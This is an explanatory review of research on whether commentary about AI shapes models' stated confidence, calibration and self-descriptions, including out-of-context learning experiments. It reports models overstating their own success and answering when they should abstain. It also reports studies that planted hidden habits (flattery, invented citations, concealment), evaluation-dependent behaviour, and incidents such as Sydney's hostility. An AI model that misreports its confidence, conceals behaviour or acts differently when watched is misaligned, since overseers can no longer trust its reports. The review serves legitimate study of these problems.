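# How Public Commentary About AI Shapes Models' Descriptions of Their Own Uncertainty

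## What the question is, and how a model states uncertainty

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by predicting text. Most of that text comes from the web, and some of it is about AI, including news reports, research papers, forum complaints and novels. One common complaint is that chatbots never admit ignorance, and developers then train new chatbots on text that contains it. Researchers don't yet know whether this changes what the new models say about their own uncertainty or how they behave when unsure. They designed most of the relevant experiments to study something else.

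Suppose a user asks a chatbot how reliable it is, and it replies that it often sounds confident when it is wrong. The reply is quite possibly true, but it could have come about in at least three ways. Some process inside the model may have detected a mismatch between its tone and its accuracy. Its developer may have trained it to answer like that. Or it may have learned this from text about chatbots. OpenAI's public help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns, in nearly the same words, that ChatGPT "might sound confident—even when it's wrong". A model that had learned from that page, or from similar articles, could produce the reply without drawing on anything about its own record.

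Real exchanges have the same ambiguity. In *Talking about truth with ChatGPT*, Freiberger (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 whether its confidence matched its accuracy, and it answered "mostly, but not perfectly". Asked for the capital of Equatorial Guinea, it answered Malabo with 99% certainty, explaining that it was not fully certain because the government was moving the capital to Ciudad de la Paz and might already have done so. Freiberger had assumed that the 99% directly translated some internal probability, but ChatGPT replied that it was a qualitative estimate, reached by "reasoning". That explanation is also a statement by the model about itself, and its origin is just as unclear.

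### From web text to chatbot

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes a huge corpus split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts its parameters to predict each next token a little better. At this stage it learns to continue any kind of document, including documents about AI.

Midtraining follows in the same format, but on a smaller and more selective body of text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no settled meaning and provisionally defines it as any intermediate phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more code, mathematics and instruction-style text mixed with general data. These stages produce a base model, which can continue a news story or a chat transcript but has had no dedicated training to take on a particular character.

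Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually start with example conversations for it to imitate, then show it pairs of better and worse replies, then let it produce its own replies and reward the good ones.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its makers publish the data for every stage of training. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the smaller version was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in midtraining (including a phase that teaches the model to handle long documents) and 45 billion in post-training. Post-training therefore supplies about 0.7% of the tokens. That share is a poor measure of its influence, because post-training data is aimed at the behaviour that users see and post-training takes a much larger share of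 the effort. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that post-training took about nine of the 56 days spent training the larger version.

A base model can reflect data its developers chose as well as ordinary web text. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for later training. So when a base model answers like an assistant, some of that behavior may come from data that a developer chose for the purpose.

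### Four things that "uncertainty" can mean

People who say that a chatbot "doesn't know what it doesn't know" may mean any of four things. The example of Equatorial Guinea can illustrate all four, though its token figure is invented because Freiberger had no access to the real one.

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | The probability that the model's own computation assigns to its answer | 0.97 for "Malabo" |
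| Stated confidence | The certainty that the model expresses about one answer | "I am 99% sure" |
| Abstention | Declining to answer because one does not know | "I don't know what the capital is" |
| Self-description | A general statement that the model makes about itself | "I am often overconfident" |

Token confidence needs a little arithmetic when an answer runs to several tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, build the probability of a whole answer up from its tokens. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$ made of the tokens $a_1$ to $a_T$, it is

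$$P(a \mid q) = P(a_1 \mid q) \times P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) \times \cdots \times P(a_T \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{T-1}).$$

The probability a model assigns to an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. If "Malabo" takes two tokens, with probabilities 0.98 and 0.99, the product is about 0.97. Long answers have small products even when each token is predictable, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens, to compare answers of different lengths. Chatbot users ordinarily see only the words of the answer.

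The line between stated confidence and self-description is easier to miss because both are sentences about the model. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate comparisons between particular questions ("I am more confident on" this one than on that one) from claims about a whole class of questions ("My accuracy on math questions is ~70%"), but treat both as self-description in a broad sense. A narrower usage, which counts only claims about a class as self-description, is better for studying the effect of AI commentary because commentary is general. A model may learn from commentary that chatbots invent references, but it will seldom learn how likely it is to be right about a particular question.

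### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy, so that answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compute

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

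where $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$, and $\mathrm{acc}$ and $\mathrm{conf}$ the share of right answers and the average confidence in that bin.

A model that gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets six right has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.3, because all ten answers fall in one bin with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6. If it gives ten more answers at 50% confidence and gets five right, the second bin has no gap between confidence and accuracy. Each bin then holds half the answers, so the ECE over all twenty is 0.15.

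Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can push ECE toward zero merely by quoting its overall accuracy. Suppose the model that gave the first ten answers absorbs the message that AI systems are overconfident, and now says 60% every time. Its ECE drops to zero, but it is no better at telling its six right answers from its four wrong ones. To catch this, researchers also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the model in this example scores 0.5 both before and after the change. So commentary could, in principle, improve a model's calibration without giving it any new information about which answers to doubt.

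A user who wanted to check a chatbot's self-description against a measurement would usually not find one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none of the reports included calibration results.

### How the four come apart

Token confidence and stated confidence can differ on the same questions. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared them in seven models on a multiple-choice exam in African languages and in English. Token confidence was better calibrated in the African languages, with an ECE of 0.429 against 0.561 for stated confidence, while in English the two were about equal. Other comparisons favour stated confidence, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how one measures, even when the answers are held fixed.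 I would therefore not expect either to be better in general, but one cannot substitute for the other. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that, in a model's internal activity, information about accuracy lies along a direction nearly perpendicular to that of stated confidence.

Abstention is a separate matter again. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a right answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would cost $\lambda$ points and an abstention would score zero. Under those rules a model with confidence $c$ should answer only if

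$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

which is 91% at a penalty of 10 and 99% at a penalty of 100. The models went on answering almost everything. On a set of very hard questions, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano (a small OpenAI model) stated an average confidence of 51%, and its choice to answer or abstain agreed with its own stated confidence only 19% of the time. When Wang and colleagues applied the threshold to its stated confidence from outside, its average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004. The stated numbers held usable information, and the model's decisions ignored it.

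Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, reports a result that is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding, although it appears to be the reverse. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, and was only then told that it could either commit to the answer or withdraw it. Across four models that do not reason at length before answering, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran measured which answers a model withdraws, while Wang and colleagues measured whether it withdraws more of them as the penalty for mistakes increases. A model can withdraw the answers it is least confident in and still withdraw too many or too few for the penalty.

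Self-description may be the least connected to the rest. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 25 models how well various statements described them, including "I state things plainly without qualifying language". Human raters then judged samples of the same models' writing. Across five broad traits, the average correlation between self-description and human rating was 0.09. For the trait closest to confidence, a mixture of boldness, originality and strong opinions, it was 0.10. These results rule out a strong link across all five traits, but with only 25 models the uncertainty on any one trait is wide (from −0.33 to 0.47 for boldness), so a modest link on a single trait is possible.

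### The hypothesis in five premises

The claim that AI commentary shapes how models express uncertainty is really a chain, and it needs every link:

1. The training corpus contains much text on how AI systems handle uncertainty.
2. Models act on descriptions they have only read, even when nothing in the current prompt mentions them (out-of-context learning).
3. The Assistant, the character that post-training teaches a model to present to users, takes descriptions of AI as descriptions of itself.
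4. The effect survives post-training.
5. No other cause explains the same statements and behaviour better.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, in which models were pretrained from scratch on corpora with different content about AI. The differences changed how often the models chose harmful actions in invented scenarios, and post-training weakened the effect without removing it. This supports the premises that models act on descriptions of AI, that they apply those descriptions to themselves, and that the effect survives post-training, but only for misaligned behaviour. The study did not measure calibration or abstention. Its filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, but it searched for text about AI in general and about sinister non-human characters, so the share that discusses models' uncertainty must be smaller, and could be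 far smaller.

The hypothesis most obviously struggles to meet the requirement that no rival cause explain the evidence better. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions on a general-knowledge exam. Post-training together with the chat format raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 15.8 percentage points on average; for the smaller Llama 3.1 model, it rose from 0.066 to 0.167. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) also found that base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. The base models had already been trained on whatever their pretraining corpora contained about overconfident AI, yet their token confidence was not badly wrong.

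A defender of the hypothesis could reply that a base model completing an exam paper has no particular reason to treat descriptions of AI as relevant, and that they might begin to matter only once post-training has taught the model to speak as an AI. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran the post-trained models without the chat format, and most of the damage (13.1 of the 15.8 points) remained. This counts somewhat against the reply, though a model may go on acting as the Assistant without the formatting. On this evidence, post-training is the better explanation of overconfidence, but commentary may also contribute.

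### A weak version and a strong one

The weak version of the hypothesis is that commentary changes what models say about themselves in general. The strong version is that, when models are unsure, commentary changes how much confidence they state in a particular answer, how much they hedge, and whether they abstain.

The weak version requires only that a model repeat, as a description of itself, what it has read about AI models. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports that models' predictions of their own behaviour were no more accurate than their answers about "capable AI agents in general". This is consistent with the weak version, although that general picture could come from post-training as easily as from the web. Evidence for the weak version is not evidence for the strong one. If self-description and behaviour are as loosely connected as Contreras found, a developer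 could change everything a model says about its own overconfidence without changing how overconfident its answers are.

The strong version also has to specify whether the commentary raises or lowers a model's stated confidence. A model trained on many statements that AI systems bluff might bluff more, because that is how AIs behave in its training text. Or it might state lower confidence, as if those statements were a warning. If both effects occurred, they could cancel out, and an experiment that measured only the average could find no change.

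## What people write about AI and uncertainty, and whether it is true

The first premise is that training corpora contain a good deal of text about how AI systems handle uncertainty. People clearly write such text, but it is harder to say how much of it ends up in a model's training data and whether it is accurate. Accuracy matters because if a model repeats a false description of itself, that description cannot have come from self-knowledge.

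### Kinds of commentary

News coverage is mostly about overconfidence and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). A typical example is Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It*, which lists "No Self-Awareness" among its key facts. Research papers make the same point more carefully, often in passing. Pres and colleagues, for example, remark that models are "often systematically overconfident". People on forums are blunter, and usually complain that a chatbot always has an answer and will invent one rather than say it doesn't know.

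Other writing mainly tries to explain how models work. Many readers take "it just predicts the next word" to mean that a model cannot know whether it is right. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, collects slogans of this type, including "bullshit generators", which began as a reference to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" to mean indifference to truth. Lin objects that "just autocomplete" describes how developers train a base model, and leaves out the later training and the search tools that shape the finished product. Researchers use the next-word argument too. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) holds that a model learns how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they express it.

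Fiction about AI is older and mostly features confident machines. HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, calls its series incapable of error and then wrongly predicts that a working part will fail. C-3PO in *Star Wars* puts the odds against getting through an asteroid field at 3,720 to 1, but the ship gets through.

Public text about AI also includes chatbots' own replies, which users have posted online since ChatGPT appeared. Many open with "As an AI language model" and then give a disclaimer about opinions, recent events or possible mistakes. These replies are in the first person, so a base model that continues one is already writing as an AI. They are also shaped by post-training, so one model's post-training influences the next model's pretraining text. This makes the effects of pretraining and post-training hard to separate across generations of models.

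### How much there is

Tice and colleagues used a broad filter, which flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data. It flags any page containing certain terms, such as "OpenAI", "LLM" or "transformer", so it would presumably flag a page about electrical transformers too. It also flags documents that contain both terms of certain pairs, such as "robot" and "dangerous", anywhere in the text. One flagged document is a report of a public meeting on the ethics of military AI, which also mentions a robot that finds land mines.

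The share of the training data flagged, 9.30%, is partly a design choice. Tice and colleagues wanted a list that would catch all 230 examples of hostile or misaligned machines in a hand-labelled set while flagging less than 10% of the data. The corpus is also old. Its text comes from web pages crawled before 2023, and ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the corpus can contain very little about today's chatbots, and newer corpora must contain more.

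Nobody seems to have published a count of text specifically about AI and uncertainty. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) examines newspaper articles and posts from verified Twitter accounts, but its search terms, which include "chatbot" and "big data", capture writing about AI in general. If 1% of the flagged text discussed AI and uncertainty (an invented figure, used to give a sense of scale), that would be 0.09% of the corpus, or about 465 million tokens out of 500 billion. Tice and colleagues shifted their models' behaviour with roughly ten times that amount, about 5 billion tokens of synthetic documents.

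Text that chatbots wrote is easier to measure. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that an AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 11.6% on the best-connected sites and 27.5% on the least connected, which are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages.

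Presumably few of these pages discuss AI. A roofing contractor's page may still contain the hedging typical of the chatbot that wrote it, but a model that picks up this hedging is imitating a style, whereas the hypothesis requires it to act on a description of AI.

### Are models overconfident about their own abilities?

The claim that AI models are overconfident is true on the whole. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama) to predict their own success before attempting a task. In the first experiment, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 Python problems and separately tried to solve them. The prompt warned that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake. Every model overestimated itself. More capable Claude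 models did so less, while GPT and Llama models showed no trend. Most models tended to give higher odds to the problems they could solve than to the ones they couldn't, but they were far from perfect at telling them apart.

In the second experiment, a model received nine coding contracts in turn, each paying $1 for correct code and costing $1 for incorrect code. For each contract, the model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. Barkan and colleagues chose problems that each model had an even chance of being able to solve, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to accept fewer contracts and earned much more, while GPT-4.1 barely changed. No model lowered its predicted success rate to the true 50%.

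The instructions in that experiment included a brief comment to the model that accepting a contract and then failing "indicates that you were overconfident". Some models given this comment became more cautious and others did not, but the failures themselves may have caused the added caution.

The models' decisions were roughly rational given their inflated estimates. This is in tension with Wang and colleagues' finding that models don't use their own stated confidence when choosing whether to answer. The difference may be due to format, since Barkan and colleagues had the models write the probability and the decision on a single line.

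In the third experiment, ten models worked through 499 real software repairs and gave a new estimate after every tool call (a command the model runs). All the Claude Sonnet models, the family that had improved most in the first experiment, became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, compared chatbots with people. Asked to predict American football results, ChatGPT expected to get 67.1% right and got 66.4%. Bard, as Google then called Gemini, expected 65.7% and got 56.7%. The human volunteers expected 58.7% and got 60.6%. In a later trivia game of 22 questions, each with two possible answers, everyone estimated their score both before and after playing:

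| Player | Average score | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

ChatGPT and Gemini fit the complaint. Claude Sonnet underestimated its performance both before and after playing, though in a second quiz its estimate afterwards was slightly too high. Both Claude models' estimates became more accurate after playing, while the humans' did not. Across the five studies, the chatbots' calibration error was smaller than the humans' in 13 of 24 comparisons, about equal in four and larger in seven.

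The Neuroscience News article, which came from Carnegie Mellon University, covers the same research. Its key facts include the claim that "Unlike humans, AI fails to adjust confidence after poor performance". Further down, the article mentions that Sonnet was less overconfident than the other models, but its most vivid example is Gemini, which recognised an average of 0.93 out of 20 sketches and afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14.40. This is the second account on the web to turn the paper's accurate but mixed results into a general claim about AI, which is easier for both people and models to retain.

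Newer results confirm the overconfidence on long tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult software tasks, then had a separate instance of the same model review each result. The reviewing instances estimated success rates of 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex (actual 35%), 77% for Gemini 3 Pro (actual 22%) and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5 (actual 27%). When Claude judged unfinished work, its average estimate dropped to 17% by the three-quarter mark, which was too low. The drop did not track failure, since Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on tasks that succeeded and by 38 on those that failed. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports overconfidence in every model on command-line tasks, ranging from 13 points for GLM-5.2 to 41 for the small Qwen3.5-9B.

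The evidence that models are overconfident is more mixed for short questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found that they were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, but underconfident on easy ones. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, and two models scored better than the human tester. Learning only that "AI is overconfident" would therefore mislead a model about easy questions.

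The measurements support the "just text" argument less well. If stated confidence were only a borrowed manner of speaking, it should not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the trivia game, Sonnet's confidence had an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, and the humans' had 0.50. But *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study on judging the age of writers, found no useful signal in the stated confidence of five out of six frontier models. How informative stated confidence is seems to depend heavily on the task and the model, which the "just text" argument doesn't account for.

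### Do chatbots ever admit ignorance?

The complaint that AI models never say they don't know is false if taken literally. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45% of the questions it had to answer from memory, and GPT-5 declined 13%.

A weaker form of the complaint is better supported. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual recall whose score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. Artificial Analysis (2025), the firm behind the test, published the first results in November 2025, and even the best models scored only slightly above zero. The top score later rose to 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and then to 44 (GPT-6 Astra). About a year after the launch, Claude Fable 5.2 led the firm's table with 67.

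Fable 5.2, the leading model, got 79% of the questions right, so its score of 67 implies that it got about 12% wrong and abstained on about 9%. When it didn't give the right answer, it still gave a wrong one more than half the time instead of abstaining. For GPT-5.5, which got 57% right and scored 20, that figure is about 86%. Much of the progress comes from greater knowledge.

### The time lag

People write about the models they have used, and some months later developers train new models on that text. The new models may differ from the ones described. In November 2025, the best models were right barely more often than wrong on this test. A model that learned this from its training text in 2026 and applied it to itself could be badly mistaken.

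There can be a long lag between testing a model and training later models on the published results. Cash and colleagues collected their football predictions from ChatGPT-3.5 between November 2023 and January 2024, and published in July 2025. Any model trained on the paper, or on the news about it, came later still. The headline refers only to "AI Chatbots", without a version or a date, so it gives a later model no indication that the description may be out of date.

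Disclaimers also go out of date. Early chatbots often said, correctly, that they could not look up recent events, but many current products can search the web. Lin found a related confusion in the AI policies that academic publishers had in April 2026. SAGE, for instance, warned authors that a model's knowledge might stop at a particular year. That is a fair description of what a model learns from training, but it may not be true of a product with a search tool.

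Developers' reports do little to correct outdated descriptions. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), the 2023 GPT-4 report was the last from a major developer to include calibration curves. Some descriptions do remain accurate. Barkan and colleagues found in 2025 that models overestimate their success on long tasks, and results from 2026 show the same.

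### Mistaken identity and named systems

A model that mistakes itself for another system might apply commentary about that system to itself. The mistaken identity, at least, is well documented. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, with some naming more than one. In *STEMMA* (2026), which used prompts designed to confuse models, those that misidentified their maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

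Public commentary may not be the cause of this pattern. *Just Ask* attributes it to fine-tuning data in which text from the prominent laboratories is common. A model trained on ChatGPT's replies could call itself ChatGPT even if its training data contained no journalism. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) separates confusion about a model's name from confusion about its capabilities, where a model claims abilities that belong to another. The second kind is more relevant here. A model that identifies itself as ChatGPT might also describe its own reliability the way people describe ChatGPT's, but this is conjecture.

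Stories about named systems can also be wrong from the start. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has said that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website Taskrabbit to solve a visual puzzle and lied about being a robot. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) calls the story "wildly misleading", citing the transcripts of the experiment. Harari told it on two television programmes and in the *New York Times*, so his version probably appears many times in models' training data.

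People often cite two cases as evidence that chatbots learn from what is written about them. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, declared its love to the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose, whose account of the conversation became famous. In 2024 Roose reported that other companies' chatbots were now hostile to him. Their replies are on record, but the idea that the models learned this hostility from coverage of Sydney is a guess, and testing it would require training a model without that coverage. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answered "Hitler" when users asked for its surname. xAI explained that Grok had searched the web and found a meme about earlier posts in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". If that is right, the answer came from text Grok retrieved while responding, so the case is not evidence that models learn such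 descriptions in training.

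## How models learn to act on descriptions

The second premise requires out-of-context learning, in which a description that appeared only in a model's training text, perhaps months earlier, changes what the model does in a conversation where nobody mentions it. A web search like the one Grok apparently ran is not enough. Most of the evidence for out-of-context learning involves fictional chatbots, which researchers invented so that no model could already know about them.

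### Instructions, examples and descriptions

Suppose a user asks a chatbot in English what the weather is like, and it answers in German. The model may be following an instruction in the prompt, or copying a German answer to the same question in its training data. But if the only relevant text is a statement in the training data, written in English, that this chatbot answers in German, then the model has learned the behaviour from a description, with no example to copy.

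Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) define out-of-context reasoning more exactly in *Taken out of context*. A model reasons out of context if a training document influences its response to a prompt and the connection between the two is not obvious. Influence here means, roughly, that the response would have been different if the training data had lacked that document and every other document with the same information. Showing this requires comparing models trained on different data, so a conversation with a single chatbot can't establish it.

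### The Pangolin experiments

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots and wrote a one-sentence description of each. Pangolin, for instance, answers in German. They then finetuned (further trained) base models, mainly versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, on a small dataset containing only these descriptions. At test time, the prompt contained a chatbot's name and a question, and the model had to write the chatbot's reply. Pangolin's prompt did not mention German.

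At first, the training set contained 300 identical copies of each description, and the method failed. The best score across the seven tasks was 6%, compared with 2% for GPT-3 without the extra training, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the scoring.

They then had ChatGPT write 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%. Adding descriptions of three other chatbots, with 50 examples of each one's behaviour, raised it to 37% for the largest GPT-3 model. None of these examples showed a tested behaviour, but the model could learn from them that a chatbot's description predicts its replies. The examples did not improve accuracy without the paraphrases.

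In 2023, it was still unclear why paraphrases matter so much. One clue is that a model trained on a sentence of the form "A was the mayor of B" did not become more likely to name A when asked for the mayor of B. A model that learns a fact in one wording may be able to use it only when prompted in that wording. This should be less of a limitation for complaints about AI, since people have phrased them in thousands of ways.

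The average of 37% hides very uneven results:

| Chatbot | Described task | Largest GPT-3 | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always reply "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% | 98% |
| Raccoon | Give the opposite of an adjective | 70% | 31% |
| Aardvark | Give a country's calling code | 60% | 0% |
| Narwhal | State the sentiment of the input | 10% | 35% |
| Kakapo | Pick out the name in the input | 10% | 0% |
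| Pangolin | Answer in German | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0% | 0% |

With the default prompt, both models scored zero on Pangolin, the paper's leading example. In a later experiment with another prompt format, GPT-3 models did answer mostly in German, as Pangolin's description required. The easiest task was repeating a stock sentence about oneself, which is close to what the weak version of the hypothesis requires. Neither model could act at all on the description of Albatross, the one of the seven chatbots that most resembles an unreliable chatbot.

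In a harder condition, the model had to combine facts from two documents. One said that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin, and the other said that Pangolin answers in German. The prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant. The best model averaged 9%. AI commentary poses a similar problem, because a text that says "chatbots bluff" does not identify the model now writing as a chatbot.

Accuracy on the easier condition grew with model size, from 10% for the smallest of the four GPT-3 models to 37% for the largest. Part of that growth reflects general ability, since larger models also did better when the description was in the prompt. Reciting a description was much easier than acting on it. Given enough data, even the smallest models learned to recite nearly perfectly, but they improved less at the tasks themselves.

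Berglund and colleagues also mixed ordinary web text into the descriptions. Accuracy fell only modestly, even when web text made up 80% of the data. This gives the hypothesis some support, but the remaining 20% is a far larger share than commentary on AI and uncertainty could make up in a real corpus.

Real commentary also contradicts itself. In another experiment, two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot, and the rest of the training data supported one outlet's descriptions 75% of the time. When asked about new chatbots, GPT-3 gave that outlet's description in 92% of cases, although it only had to recall the description, not act on it. *Tell, don't show* (2023) found that statements shifted models' predictions even when examples in the training data conflicted with them. This influence grew only a little with model size. A web corpus contains both complaints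 that chatbots never admit ignorance and transcripts in which they do, and these findings suggest that the transcripts would not necessarily cancel out the complaints.

### Larger models and broader behaviour

Later experiments use many more documents and much better models. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that described language models as writing type hints only when someone is evaluating them. Type hints are optional notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. Baek and colleagues then gave the models programming questions, half in the style of an AI researcher and half in the style of an ordinary user, and checked the models' code for type hints.

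This description resembles AI commentary in form more than Pangolin's does, because it concerns language models in general and applies only under a condition. But Baek and colleagues wanted it as a measuring tool for a study of flattery. Their main result was that further training on flattering answers made the type hints follow the style of the question more closely, with a significant effect in three of four models. This provides little evidence about the effect of the documents alone.

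Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used a similar design. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 documents about a fictional family of models that add a special symbol to their answers under a stated condition. The trained model could add the symbol when it judged that the condition held. It also reasoned at length in writing about whether the condition held and whether to add the symbol. Berglund and colleagues had avoided prompts that led to such reasoning. A model that reasons in writing can connect two documents one step at a time, so the 9% from 2023 is probably a poor guide to what current models can do.

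Models can also learn broad behaviours from descriptions. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set out to build models with hidden habits for auditors to find. They wrote 40,000 documents per habit, each set describing fictional tests that had found the habit in a model called PRISM-4. The fourteen habits included flattering the user, deferring to users who are wrong, and inventing citations on AI safety. The documents were enough to produce the habit in Llama 3.3 70B when the prompt identified it as PRISM-4.

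Sheshadri and colleagues trained other copies on conversations that demonstrated the same habits. When asked, the copies trained on descriptions acknowledged their habit more readily than the copies trained on demonstrations, and this difference remained after further training to conceal the habit. Descriptions therefore seem especially effective at changing what a model says about itself, which favours the weak version of the hypothesis over the strong one.

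### From behaviour back to description

In all these experiments, the model starts from a name or a condition and produces the behaviour. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model can infer the name from the behaviour. Abduction is inference to the best explanation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of Pangolin, of a version of Albatross that answers yes-or-no questions wrongly, and of a new chatbot, Axolotl, that uses words beginning with vowels. They then showed it a conversation in which its own earlier replies were in German, and asked it for its name.

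GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it had seen no earlier replies. The method failed for Albatross and Axolotl, and it failed for all three chatbots with the smaller GPT-4o mini. This is thin evidence, since the method worked in only one of six cases. The 49% is still striking, because descriptions of a fictitious chatbot had led GPT-4o to adopt its name about half the time without any cue.

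Imran and colleagues also trained GPT-4o in seven rounds to use more and more words beginning with vowels. A copy that had already learned Axolotl's description got as far in four rounds as a copy that hadn't did in seven. GPT-4o mini showed no such difference. Berglund and colleagues had found a larger effect with a small LLaMA model. They rewarded it for cheerful film reviews, but gave ten times the reward for writing in German, which the prompt never mentioned. When its earlier training data included Pangolin's description, the model wrote in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps. Without the description, it never found the larger reward.

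A description can also have no visible effect until later training brings it out. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, wrote documents about fictitious characters with two unrelated traits. Ducky, for example, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After training on the documents, the friendship trait appeared in 0% of replies. After further training on question-and-answer pairs that showed only the rubber-duck style, the model began urging users to let their friendships lapse. Across three characters and two models, the trait missing from the question-and-answer pairs appeared in 23% to 93% of replies. It did not appear in models that had not been trained on the documents.

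The model also combined links from different documents. When a second set of documents paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky, training on the rubber-duck style alone produced whisky recommendations in 64% of replies. The documents had no effect on their own, possibly in part because the brief for some of the documents in this study said that general AI assistants lack these traits.

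These results lend some support to the idea that commentary does not affect a base model but does affect the model after post-training. Commentary often describes a confident tone and invented facts together, so training a model to sound more confident might also make it invent facts. This is an extrapolation from Hahm and colleagues, who did not test it, but good calibration in base models would not rule it out.

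### One direction in the activations

Training a model on one thing can change much else about it. Researchers now use the term out-of-context learning for generalisation from examples as well as from descriptions. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) mentions a model that learned to write insecure code and could then report that its code was insecure. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined several such cases in Google's Gemma 3 12B and found a simple mechanism.

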